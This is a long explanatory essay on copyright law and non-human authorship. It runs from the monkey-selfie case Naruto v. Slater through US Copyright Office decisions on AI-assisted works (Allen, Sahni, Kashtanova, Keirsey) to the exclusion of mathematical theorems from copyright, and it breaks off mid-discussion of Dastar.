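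Slater asked the judge to dismiss the case at the start, when a US court has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. In the *Motion to Dismiss the Complaint for Lack of Standing*, Dhuey called PETA's account of the photograph "fundamentally erroneous" but argued that the only relevant fact was that the plaintiff was a monkey. He added that Slater supported legal standing for animals in other areas, such as laws written to protect them. The motion succeeded, so no court ever examined who had set up the camera or framed the picture.

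Judge Orrick dismissed the case, *Naruto v. David John Slater et al*, in January 2016. He found that the Copyright Act does not mention animals, that courts had referred to "persons" or "human beings" when discussing authorship, and that neither he nor PETA could find a case extending authorship to an animal. He also relied on the *Compendium*, including its monkey example, to the extent he found it persuasive. PETA objected that the manual concerned registration, which foreign works like these did not need. Orrick replied that it was still a guide to what authorship means.

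Orrick did address authorship, writing that Naruto "is not an 'author' within the meaning of the Copyright Act". But he ruled only on whether the monkey was an author, and did not discuss in his decision whether Slater was.

### The settlement that did not end the case

PETA appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Engelhardt withdrew, which left PETA as Naruto's only representative. The judges were openly skeptical at oral argument in July 2017. PETA and Slater settled that September, and Slater agreed to give a quarter of his future earnings from the pictures to charities that protect the macaques' habitat. Both sides then asked the court to dismiss the appeal and vacate (cancel) Orrick's judgment.

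PETA defended the second request in *Naruto Opposition* (2017), arguing that the judgment would otherwise bind Naruto unjustly, because it was unsettled whether PETA was entitled to represent him. The court refused both requests on April 13, 2018 (Competitive Enterprise Institute, *Brief of Amicus Curiae of CEI in Naruto v. Slater*). *When a Crested Macaque Is a Necessary Party* (Above the Law, 2018) gives the judges' reasons. The request came nearly two months after the argument, when the judges had already put considerable work into the case, and Naruto was not a party to the settlement. The judges also suspected that PETA, which might bring more such cases, was "manipulating precedent" by avoiding a decision it expected to lose.

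### What the appeals court held

The court issued its decision ten days later, and the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) contains the full text. Judge Carlos Bea, writing for himself and one colleague, addressed three questions.

Bea first found that PETA did not qualify as Naruto's "next friend", a person who sues for someone unable to do so, such as a child. A next friend needs a significant relationship with that person, and PETA claimed no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal. Bea added that Congress has authorized next friends only for people. The case continued because a court can find other ways to protect a party who has no next friend, and competent lawyers had argued Naruto's side.

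The second question was whether Naruto had standing under Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real disputes in which the plaintiff has suffered an injury that a court can remedy. The judges felt bound by *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, a 2004 decision of their own court. The self-appointed lawyer for all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins had sued over injuries from the US Navy's sonar. The suit failed, but the court held that nothing in Article III prevents an animal from having a real dispute. PETA alleged that Slater's sales had cost Naruto money, which was enough under *Cetacean*. Bea thought *Cetacean* was wrong and urged his court to reconsider it.

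Finally, Bea asked whether Naruto had statutory standing, which is a statute's permission to sue under it. Under *Cetacean*, animals have this permission only if Congress plainly gives it to them. Congress did not do so in the Copyright Act, so Naruto lost. Bea found support in the Act's references to an author's children, widow and widower, because animals do not marry or have legal heirs. Lowering the Bar's *Ninth Circuit* notes that this part takes up about three of the document's 41 pages.

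The third judge, N. Randy Smith, agreed that Naruto must lose but would have decided only the first question. He thought a court has no power over a case brought by an unqualified next friend, so he would have dismissed the appeal and vacated Orrick's ruling on the Copyright Act. If one more judge had agreed with him, the case would have left no decision on animals and copyright to cite.

| Question | Trial court, 2016 | Appeals court, 2018 |
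|---|---|---|
| Can an animal have standing under the Constitution? | No ruling | Yes, because of *Cetacean* |
| Does the Copyright Act let an animal sue? | No | No |
| Is Naruto an author under the Act? | No | No ruling |
| Is Slater the author? | No ruling | No ruling |
| Is the photograph in the public domain? | No ruling | No ruling |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. Someone can own a copyright and still be unable to sue over it, as when the owner of a US work has not registered it. The appeals court's holding would be true whether the macaque was an author with no way to enforce its rights, Slater was the author, or nobody was. Orrick ruled out the first possibility but did not decide between the other two.

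Summaries of the case often overstate what the court decided. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which had filed a brief against vacating Orrick's judgment, describes it as a ruling "that only humans can own a copyright". Orrick did not rule that, and it is not the law, because companies can own copyrights. Slater won, and the appeals court ordered PETA to pay his legal fees for the appeal. But he won because the monkey could not sue him, so he could not use the ruling against Wikimedia.

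Letters Blogatory's *Monkey Selfie Case* quotes a statement in which PETA maintained after the decision that Naruto "undeniably took the photos". The appeals court had no reason to deny this, and Slater's own book, which claims the copyright for him, credits a macaque in its captions with taking the picture. Nicole Pallotta's *En Banc Review Requested in “Monkey Selfie” Copyright Case* reports that a judge of the court called for a larger panel to rehear the case. The court declined that August, which left *Cetacean* in place.

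### What later AI cases took from it

Lawyers connected the case with AI almost at once. Above the Law expected the decision to affect programs that create works on their own. The law firm Banner Witcoff's *Monkey See, Monkey Do* (2018) predicted that people would cite the ruling to argue that nobody has statutory standing to sue over AI-created works. In 2023 guidance on works containing AI-generated material, the Copyright Office cited the ruling as an example of the human-authorship requirement.

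The prediction about standing fits Stephen Thaler's lawsuit badly. Thaler, a human, sued in his own name, so no next friend was needed and the test from *Cetacean* did not apply. The test would matter only if someone sued in the name of an AI system, as PETA sued in Naruto's.

Bea's reading of the Act is more applicable to AI cases. Dhuey cited the provisions on widows and children in his motion to dismiss, Bea adopted the argument in 2018, and the D.C. Circuit relied on some of the same provisions against Thaler in 2025. These provisions are evidence of what Congress meant by "author", no matter who sues. Bea used them only to decide who may sue, so the D.C. Circuit was right to cite his decision as implying the human-authorship requirement rather than establishing it.

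One of Bea's arguments works less well for AI. PETA had pointed out that companies can sue for infringement although the Act never expressly permits it. Bea answered partly that humans form and own companies, and animals do not. Humans also build and own AI systems, so this answer distinguishes companies from macaques more clearly than from AI systems. A better distinction is that a company acts for the people who make it up and its lawsuits protect their rights, while an AI system is not an association of people.

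### How a monkey differs from an AI system

Nobody designed the macaque, so if Slater was not the author of the photograph, no other human was a plausible candidate. A ruling that the monkey was not an author would therefore leave only Slater to consider. A ruling that an AI system is not an author leaves at least two candidates, the person who used the system and the people who built it. Thaler was both. Germain writes that after *Thaler* nobody can own what an AI creates, not even the person who used it. That goes beyond the decision, which did not decide Thaler's claim to be the author as the system's builder and user.

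The two also differ in how a person can direct them. Slater chose how the camera would record the scene, but he could not ask the macaque for a wider smile. A person using an image generator can often choose the scene, asking for a smiling monkey, a low angle and soft light, but does not control how the system renders it. Neither position is clearly closer to authorship, so even a court ruling for Slater would not settle the AI user's claim.

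A macaque has interests of its own, since it can feel pain and needs a forest to live in, and money from a photograph could help protect that forest. Smith doubted that these interests were enough. "We have no idea whether animals or objects wish to own copyrights", he wrote, and he asked whether an animal could take on the duties that come with property, such as paying tax on royalties. He worried most that an organization could attribute its own goals to an animal that could not object. Bea accused PETA of doing this and suggested that Naruto, if he understood what had happened, might want to sue PETA.

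Whether any AI system has interests is much less certain. Thaler believes his system is sentient, but Germain notes that many experts disagree. A chatbot, unlike a macaque, could answer Smith's question in English. But its answer would be poor evidence, because the company that trained it shaped how it responds and might profit from a particular reply. Smith's worry about people using a plaintiff for their own purposes is therefore at least as serious for AI.

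*Thaler* left unclear whether a machine fails to be an author because it lacks a mind or because it is not human. The monkey's case also helps with that question. Orrick had to assume that Naruto was intelligent, acted deliberately and understood what the shutter did, but he still ruled that Naruto was not an author. On that reading of the Act, having a mind would not be enough to make an AI system an author.

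## How much a person must contribute to count as the author

Stephen Thaler lost his case because he named a machine as the only author. Most people who make pictures with AI name themselves, so the question for them is how much of the picture they must determine. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) sets out the agency's test, under which a person is the author only of the expressive elements he or she determined, such as the words of a poem or the shapes and colors of a picture. Two artists are now asking federal courts to reject how the Office applied this test to them.

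### Why prompts are not enough

The Office published the report in January 2025 after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, about half of which addressed whether copyright can cover AI output. The vast majority of commenters agreed that copyright does not cover material generated wholly by AI and that existing law was adequate. They disagreed about works that a person had contributed to.

The Office's reasoning starts from the idea–expression distinction, the rule that copyright covers how something is expressed but never the idea, fact or discovery itself. The Office wrote that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas", in a passage quoted by the law firm Finnegan. In one of the Office's examples, a user requests a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and style, but the system determines the rhymes,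 the structure and the words in each line.

The Office also generated a picture of a cat from a detailed prompt, as IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) describes. The picture matched some of the instructions, showing a cat in glasses smoking a pipe, but not others. The system also filled in details the prompt left out, such as the cat's breed.

In the Copyright Office's view, revising and resubmitting a prompt does not strengthen a user's claim to authorship. The Office compares it to "re-rolling" dice. However often someone does this, the final picture reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation", according to the National Law Review.

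The U.S. Copyright Office defended the test more fully in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief against the artist Jason Allen. The brief relies on older cases in which one person told another what to make. A woman who explained to programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of it, because she wrote none of the code. A home builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and later approved the drawings was not an author of them. But a man who assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm in detail could be the author of the combined map, because the printers did not change the substance of what he gave them. A person can therefore delegate the making of a work and still be its author, as long as the helper's part is "rote or mechanical transcription".

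The Office makes two arguments, and improvements in AI affect them differently. One is that image generators follow prompts unreliably. The Office limited its conclusion to "current generally available technology" and, as LexBlog notes, acknowledged that the conclusion might change if tools gave users more direct control. In its brief, the government mentions models from early 2025 that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English, and says that Allen's case does not concern them.

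The comparison with commissioned work holds even if an image generator follows instructions reliably. A portrait painter who follows all of a client's wishes is still the author of the portrait, because those wishes leave the painter thousands of decisions. By this argument, the user of a more reliable image generator would be an author only if the instructions were so specific that they left almost nothing for the system to determine.

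People who use AI only to assist their own work keep full copyright in it. The law firm Reed Smith gives the example of a film company that uses AI to correct colors or sharpen a blurred shot. A writer who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes the book also keeps full copyright, because the book does not incorporate the chatbot's text.

### What a person can protect

Someone whose work contains AI-generated material can still hold copyright in part of it. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* lists the contributions the US Copyright Office recognizes.

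A person may put their own expression into an AI system, and it may still be visible in the output. The artist Kristina Kashtanova, for example, drew a picture by hand and had an AI system render it realistically. The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, for the parts of the drawing that a viewer could still make out.

A person may also qualify as an author by selecting and arranging AI-generated pieces. Copyright has long worked this way for anthologies. An editor who compiles old poems can own the copyright in their selection and order without owning any of the poems.

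Finally, a person may modify the output creatively, for example by repainting part of it. The copyright then covers the changes.

In each case the protection is narrow. If a designer adds a hand-painted bird to an AI-generated landscape, other people may not copy the bird, but they may crop it out and sell the landscape.

### *Zarya of the Dawn*

The comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combines a story by Kashtanova with pictures from Midjourney, which generates images from written descriptions. The Copyright Office registered the whole book before it learned that Kashtanova had used Midjourney. In February 2023 it decided to replace that registration with a narrower one, covering the text and the selection and arrangement of text and images on each page.

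The new registration excluded the individual pictures, although Kashtanova reported using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office's decision gives an example of how loosely Midjourney followed such prompts. When asked for a happy white bunny with low ears in front of a rainbow, Midjourney produced four pictures in which several of the bunnies have high ears, one is missing an ear, and at least one is, according to the government's lawyers, "distinctly unhappy". For a scene showing an elderly woman as a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship, it produced a woman who is not elderly in a generic science-fiction setting.

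The Copyright Office accepted that Kashtanova's edits to individual images could count as authorship. Anyone may copy a single picture, apart from any edits that qualify, but not a whole page with its text and layout.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Allen put more work into a single picture. His *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He told the Office that he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Each prompt produced a grid of four images, so he had roughly 2,500 to choose from. He picked one, had Midjourney generate four variations of it, and chose among those. He then enlarged the picture, used Photoshop to fix flaws, and enlarged it again with another AI program.

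Allen applied to register the picture with himself as sole author and did not mention AI. The Office found out from news coverage and asked for his prompts. He declined, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick, and described only the kinds of things they covered, such as scene, tone, use of color and era. The examiner agreed that Allen had "added new creative authorship" after the Midjourney stage and offered to consider registering that part if he excluded the Midjourney image. Allen wanted the whole picture registered, and the Office refused his application.

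He sued in Colorado in September 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that the effort behind his many prompts is irrelevant, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn a copyright. An art collector who rejects several versions of a commissioned painting does not become its painter. The Office adds that nothing in the record shows that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th.

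Midjourney did not learn from Allen's failed attempts, but Allen could learn from them and change his wording, so they could have shaped the final picture. The Copyright Office's better reply is that at every stage he could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again.

Allen also hurt his case by withholding his prompts. He is challenging the Copyright Office's refusal to register the picture under the law that governs federal agencies, so the judge asks whether the Office acted reasonably on the information it had. Without the prompts, he cannot show which details of the picture he asked for.

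Both sides finished their written arguments in early 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). The article expects the first court decision to address directly how much human direction is enough. By early December there was no report of a ruling. The government says that even if Allen wins, the judge can only send the application back for reconsideration, not order the Office to register the picture.

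### Ankit Sahni's photograph

Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and used an AI program called RAGHAV to render the photograph in the style of Vincent van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused several times to register the result, *Suryast*, most recently in December 2023. According to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "SURYAST"*, the Office's Review Board refused because it found that Sahni had not supplied "the expressive elements of pictorial authorship".

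On May 8, 2026, Sahni sued the Copyright Office in a federal court in California. He sued through his company, Suryast U.S. Enterprises, according to PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026). He says he is the author because he gave the program his own photograph, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026). Like Allen, he accuses the Office of acting arbitrarily, in his case by applying a blanket rule without considering the facts.

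IP & Media Law Updates suggests that Sahni may have a stronger case than Allen, because his photograph is visible in the final image and it is unclear what the Office would want him to disclaim. The Office's report partly supports him, since it concludes that copyright can cover human work that remains perceptible in AI output. The Office refused to register *Suryast* more than a year before it published that conclusion.

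But this would not give Sahni copyright in the whole image. He can claim the framing of the building and the sky, which he already owns as the photographer. Choosing Van Gogh's style is closer to an idea than to expression, and the program determined where the swirls and brushstrokes went. A sensible outcome would be a registration limited to the parts of the photograph still visible in the image.

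Sahni did register *Suryast* in Canada. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, has asked a Canadian court to correct the register. It points out that the Canadian office grants registrations through an automated system, without checking who the author was or whether the work is original. The registration is therefore little evidence that Sahni is right about authorship.

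### An image registered for selection and arrangement

In January 2025, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image made up of AI-generated pieces, by Kent Keirsey, who then led Invoke, a company that made AI image software. Keirsey generated a starting image, marked one area after another, and had the system fill each area with new material until he liked the result. He made about 35 such edits. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the pieces, but not the pieces themselves. In the Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026), he discusses registering his work.

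Allen also selected, and from far more material than Keirsey, but he chose among finished pictures. Keirsey chose the parts of one picture and decided where each would go. Allen's own lawyers conceded that picking up one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. Keirsey's picture is more like a mosaic of shells, in which the pattern can be the artist's even though the artist made none of the shells.

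Keirsey's work is one of many containing AI-generated material that the Office has registered. The Office said in January 2025 that it had registered hundreds of such works. Schliep (2026) reports in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* that the number had passed 6,000 by April 2026.

### Disclosing and disclaiming AI-generated material

Applicants whose work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material must tell the Copyright Office and exclude that material from their copyright claim. The Office asks only for a brief statement, not a list of tools or the percentage of the work that each produced.

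The Office applies the same rule to other material that an applicant did not create, so the requirement that Allen calls troubling is not specific to AI. A publisher who reissues an old novel with a new introduction and illustrations has to exclude the novel from its claim. Application forms asked for similar information as early as 1909.

The disclaimer matters most in a lawsuit, because courts presume that a copyright is valid and that the facts on the registration certificate are true. If Allen had obtained a certificate without the disclaimer and then sued a T-shirt maker for printing the unedited Midjourney image, the T-shirt maker would have had to prove that Allen was not the image's author.

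Applicants who failed to disclose AI-generated material can file a supplementary registration to correct the record. If they don't, they risk losing the benefits of registration, and the Copyright Office may take steps to cancel it, according to the National Law Review. A court can also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated the registration of a claimant who had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material.

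Cancelling a registration does not put the person's own contribution in the public domain, although the owner of a US work needs a valid registration to sue for infringement. Kashtanova lost the original certificate but kept the rights in the text and layout.

The system depends heavily on applicants' honesty. The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year, and it found out about Allen's use of AI because his picture was famous. An obscure illustrator who doesn't disclose using AI may never be caught. Disclosure of AI use in mathematics papers has the same weakness.

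### Photographers, Pollock and chance

Allen accuses the Office of a double standard. Photographers get copyright in pictures that depend on luck, and courts have suggested that an artist may adopt an accident as his own. In his view, judges should look for a spark of creativity rather than ask how much of the result was random. He also compares using AI to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The National Law Review also notes that many artists work by trial and error and keep the accidents they like.

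In its 2025 report, the Office discussed Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung paint onto canvas. He did not control where every drop landed, but he chose the colors, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and he used his own body to apply the paint. The Office concluded that what matters is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome".

This answer is hard to reconcile with the Office's other evidence. In Allen's case, the government points out that the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve very different green pitchers. If predictability does not matter, it is unclear why that variety weakens the prompt writer's claim to authorship.

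The government says the variety shows who made the decisions. Two Pollock paintings made with the same plan would differ in their drips, but Pollock would have made both. The twelve pitchers differ in shape, color and almost everything else a viewer can see, and the user decided none of it. On this view, randomness matters only as evidence of who determined the expression, and a small amount doesn't defeat a claim of authorship.

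The government also notes that a photographer's copyright does not cover everything in the frame. In a 2013 case about a news photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a church, an appeals court ruled that the photographer could not claim the pose, the clothes or the church. A television company had therefore not infringed his copyright by recreating the pose. An engraver whose hand slips has still made the accidental mark himself, whereas Allen wants to adopt marks that Midjourney made.

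These replies are enough to defeat Allen's claim to the whole picture, but they don't resolve the difficulty about snapshots that Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, raised. A bystander may choose only where to point the camera and when to press the button. The 2013 court expressly said that its case did not involve a photographer who captured a unique moment. The best defense of the bystander's copyright is that those two choices fix the composition directly, with no other system composing the picture. But Allen made hundreds of choices, far more than the bystander. A judge who took the control test seriously might have to accept that some snapshots deserve very little protection.

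### The UK rule and other countries

The United Kingdom allows copyright in computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made.

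Under this rule, Allen would not have to show that he determined what the picture looks like. Thaler might also qualify, since he built and ran his system.

The rule is less clear when one party builds a system and another uses it. Midjourney's developers trained the model and run the servers, while Allen wrote the prompts, and either could claim to have made the necessary arrangements. In 2006 an English judge held that the programmer of a pool video game, not the player, was the author of the images shown on screen during play, because the player had contributed no artistic skill. Allen has a better claim than the player because he was trying to make a picture rather than win a game, but the judgment shows that a system's user is not automatically the author of its output.

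Lawyers also disagree about whether the rule can work. British courts generally treat a work as original only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a work that by definition has no human author could meet that test.

In December 2024 the UK government asked the public whether to keep, clarify or abolish the rule in section 9(3), and leaned toward abolishing it unless there was evidence of its benefits. The rule was still the law in early 2026, when Abbott cited it to the US Supreme Court.

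India has taken a position similar to the UK's. Its Copyright Office rejected an application that named an AI system called DABUS as the author, after the system's American creator refused to amend the application. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that the office still accepted that AI-generated work can have copyright. An applicant who named a person as the author might have succeeded in India but would fail in the United States.

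### How industries live with the uncertainty

Software companies have much more at stake than artists do. Google reported in 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at about 80% (Guadamuz, 2026, *AI has no copyright?*). Software licenses, company valuations and mergers rely on copyright. Guadamuz writes that if AI-generated code has no copyright, a large part of one of the world's most profitable industries is in the public domain.

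Guadamuz, a legal scholar, suspects that people are wrong to believe, as many do, that AI works have no copyright. He describes people on social media who dislike an AI-generated video and announce that they will copy it because nobody owns it. He bets that many characters in such videos would qualify for copyright, since artists designed them by traditional methods and then animated them with AI. Many of the videos' makers do not care anyway, because they want attention more than licensing fees.

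For software, Guadamuz considers whether courts will leave large amounts of code unprotected, the law will have to change, or existing law can already protect this code. Lee's *Vibe Coding Authorship* proposes one way it could. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Lee, a law professor who also filed a brief supporting Allen, argues that people who do this are authors if they make an original selection and arrangement of the program's elements, for example by structuring its modules. Keirsey succeeded with the same argument. Protecting the selection and arrangement would stop competitors from copying a program's overall structure but might let them take individual functions.

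Figures on how much code AI writes don't show how much of it lacks an author. An engineer who specifies each function closely and rewrites the output contributes more than one who asks for a finished app, but both may count their code as AI-generated. Companies have therefore started to document what their engineers contribute and to keep people involved in high-value projects, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. They are also relying more on trade secrets, which protect valuable information as long as a company keeps it confidential, no matter who or what wrote it.

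Trade secrets are no help to open-source projects, which publish their code and let others use it under the conditions of a license. Projects enforce those conditions through copyright, so if nobody owns the copyright in a file, anyone may use the file and ignore the license.

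## What copyright leaves out: theorems and the right to be named

Nobody can copyright a theorem, whether a person or a machine proved it. Copyright can cover the words a mathematician uses to explain a proof, but anyone may use the theorem and the argument behind it without permission. US law also gives the mathematician almost no right to be named when someone uses them.

### Section 102(b) and the bookkeeping case

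Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, excludes from copyright "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author gives it. The list doesn't name theorems, but it covers them whether mathematicians invent them or discover them, a question on which philosophers disagree, because it includes both ideas and discoveries. The Copyright Office's circular *Computing and Measuring Devices* also rules out copyright in "mathematical principles, formulas, and equations". The human-authorship requirement therefore makes no difference to theorems, which have no copyright even when a human proves them.

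Section 102(b) restates a much older rule. In 1859 Charles Selden claimed copyright in a book about a new bookkeeping system. It contained an explanatory essay and blank forms, ruled in columns to show a whole day, week or month of transactions on one page or two facing pages. A man named Baker later sold account books that used much the same system with different columns and headings. After Selden's death, the owner of his copyright sued, arguing that nobody could use the system without similar forms, so a copyright in the book had to cover the system too.

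In *Baker v. Selden*, from the October 1879 term, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Selden's copyright in his book did not give him control of the system it described. Justice Bradley compared Selden to a doctor who discovers a medicine and writes a book about it. The doctor can stop others from printing the book, but needs a patent to stop them from making the medicine. Patent examiners first check that an invention is new. Nobody makes that check for a copyright, so Bradley thought that letting Selden control the system through his book would be "a surprise and a fraud upon the public".

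Bradley applied the same reasoning to mathematics. Copyright in a "work on mathematical science" does not let its author stop an engineer from using its methods, or the diagrams that explain them. But Bradley added that copying the author's way of stating those methods into another teaching book would infringe. That limit matters to mathematicians because they spend more time explaining one another's proofs than using them to build things.

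Leaving mathematical constructions out of copyright lets mathematicians work quickly. Will Sawin improved OpenAI's unit distance result within months. If copyright covered constructions, he might have needed the company's permission first, and so might anyone who wanted to improve on his result.

### Facts, effort and priority

The leading modern case is about telephone directories. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its listings to Feist, which published a directory for a much larger area. Feist used them anyway, and its directory contained 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to detect copying.

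In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), Justice O'Connor wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the first person to report a fact has discovered rather than created it. She expressly included scientific facts. A compiler can have a copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, but Rural had simply listed every subscriber in alphabetical order, so Feist won.

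Some lower courts had protected directories as a reward for the labor of compiling them, a theory lawyers call "sweat of the brow". O'Connor rejected it because "copyright rewards originality, not effort". Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that effort gives him no additional control over it under copyright.

Copyright also doesn't depend on who was first. O'Connor gave the example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Each gets a copyright, even if one finished years earlier. But when two mathematicians independently prove the same theorem years apart, most of the credit has usually gone to the first.

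### When an idea and its expression merge

Some ideas leave a writer almost no choice of words or symbols. Anyone who writes the Pythagorean theorem as an equation will end up with something close to $a^2+b^2=c^2$, so a person who owned that equation would in practice own the idea. Courts prevent this with the merger doctrine, which leaves both the idea and its expression unprotected by copyright. Samuelson, in *Reconceptualizing Copyright's Merger Doctrine*, describes the doctrine as applying when an idea can in practice take only one form or a few forms.

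The Seventh Circuit applied the doctrine to a mathematical model in *Ho v. Taflove* (2011). Seng-Tiong Ho, an engineering professor at Northwestern University, had devised a model of how electrons behave in devices that work with light. Ho and his former student Yingyan Huang sued two other Northwestern researchers for copying equations, figures and text that described it. Ho and Huang compared the model to Mickey Mouse, one particular expression of a mouse. The trial judge replied that Mickey Mouse is fictional, whereas the model mimics reality.

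The appeals court agreed that the model was an idea. It held that the equations and figures had merged with that idea, since Ho and Huang had offered no evidence that it could be expressed with different ones. The court noted that rearranging an equation does not change its substance. It called the text "a more difficult question" and acknowledged that Einstein's articles on relativity were original works even though $E=mc^2$ is not protected. Ho and Huang lost on the text as well, but only because they gave examples of alternative wording too late. The decision is therefore good authority for treating equations as free to copy, but weak authority for extending that to the surrounding text.

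The Mickey Mouse argument would probably fail even in pure mathematics, where it might look stronger because an object need not resemble anything in nature. Section 102(b) excludes ideas as well as discoveries, and nobody could use a theorem without the definitions it depends on.

### Four versions of one proof

Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago that there are infinitely many primes, the whole numbers above 1 that have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Take any finite list of primes $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, multiply them together and add 1:

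$$N = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n + 1$$

Dividing $N$ by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so $N$ must have one that is missing from the list. This means no finite list of primes can be complete. For example, if the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, then $N$ is 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

Copyright does not cover this argument, and would not even if the argument were new. The four versions below differ only in the protection their wording gets.

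Suppose a teacher writes the first version for a class:

> A collector claims that her finite collection contains every prime. If she multiplies all her primes together and adds one, dividing the result by any of them leaves a remainder of one. The new number's prime factors are therefore missing from her collection.

The teacher very likely has a copyright in this passage, because the collector, the boast and the cabinet are the teacher's own choices and the proof doesn't need them. The theorem, the trick of adding one and the logical order of the steps remain free for anyone to use. Copyright would be less certain if the teacher had written only "Multiply the primes and add one; no prime on the list divides the result." A judge might find that such a plain sentence had merged with the idea or lacked creativity, and no fixed length makes a proof safe from that objection.

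If a second teacher rewords the passage as "Given finitely many primes, consider the number one greater than their product" and continues in that manner, he has taken only Euclid's argument. He does not infringe copyright, and he can claim copyright in whatever is original in his own wording.

But he might keep the story and change the vocabulary, so that a hoarder brags about her primes and finds some missing from her cupboard. That looks like a derivative work, which adapts the protected parts of an earlier one. He would need the first teacher's permission unless he had a defense such as fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying for purposes like criticism and teaching. Under the registration manual of the U.S. Copyright Office (2021), a derivative work gets its own copyright only if it adds more than a trivial variation, and that copyright covers only the new material. Swapping "cabinet"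 for "cupboard" would not be enough. It is harder to say whether a collector with an incomplete set of primes is itself an idea that anyone may borrow, and with a passage this short, a judge could reasonably decide either way.

In the third version, someone asks a chatbot to prove that there are infinitely many primes and prints the answer unchanged. The system determined the wording, so under the human-authorship requirement the prose is in the public domain along with the proof. Anyone may reprint it word for word, though if a person had made creative changes, those could be protected. As with pictures, courts have yet to settle whether more detailed instructions would make the user the author. Copyright would also still apply to any protected text the chatbot reproduced, such as the first teacher's story.

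The fourth version is a Lean file, which could state the theorem like this:

`theorem primes_unbounded (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p`

In words, for every whole number $n$ there is a prime at least as large as $n$. There are few other ways to write that statement for Lean to check, so the line has probably merged with the idea. The proof underneath leaves more room for choice, because its author decides which intermediate facts to prove separately, what to call them and how to explain them in comments.

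The House committee's notes on section 102 explain that copyright covers the programmer's expression in a computer program but not the ideas. On that basis, a person who designed and wrote a long Lean file should have some protection for its structure and comments. The primes proof may have no protectable expression, because it takes only a few lines and Lean's grammar and library dictate much of what they contain. No court appears to have ruled on a Lean proof, so this is an inference from cases about other software and about equations. If an AI system wrote the file, even the comments are free to copy. A Lean file based on the first teacher's passage would not infringe, because it would leave out the collector and her cabinet.

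Lean users have not worried much about this, and in practice they treat the author line in a file more as a list of contacts than as a claim of ownership. When Dillies (2021) asked in *Copyright header* whose name belonged on a file after a complete rewrite, another user quoted guidance that the names should be those of people who can answer questions about the code, and called the legal side "very low-stakes".

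### Why US law rarely requires a name

The teacher who owns the copyright in the collector story can stop others from copying it but has no general right to be named as its author. In 1988, as the United States prepared to join the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, Congress declared that joining would neither expand nor reduce an author's right "to claim authorship".

Congress created a right of attribution two years later, in the Visual Artists Rights Act. Chapman Kelley relied on the act when he sued over his wildflower garden. The act covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and some photographs, if they exist as a single copy or a small signed edition. The right is personal to the artist and generally ends at the artist's death. The statute excludes books, periodicals and diagrams, so it does not cover a published proof.

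Other creators have tried to use trademark law instead. A 26-part television series based on General Eisenhower's memoir of the Second World War first aired in 1949. Time, Inc. produced it under an arrangement with Fox and transferred the copyright to Fox. Fox did not renew the copyright, so the series entered the public domain in 1977. In 1995 a company called Dastar bought tapes of the series, cut it to just over half its length, gave it a new title and sold it as its own product, with no mention of the original. Fox and two distributors sued under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids a false designation of the "origin" of goods. The trial judge awarded them double Dastar's profits.

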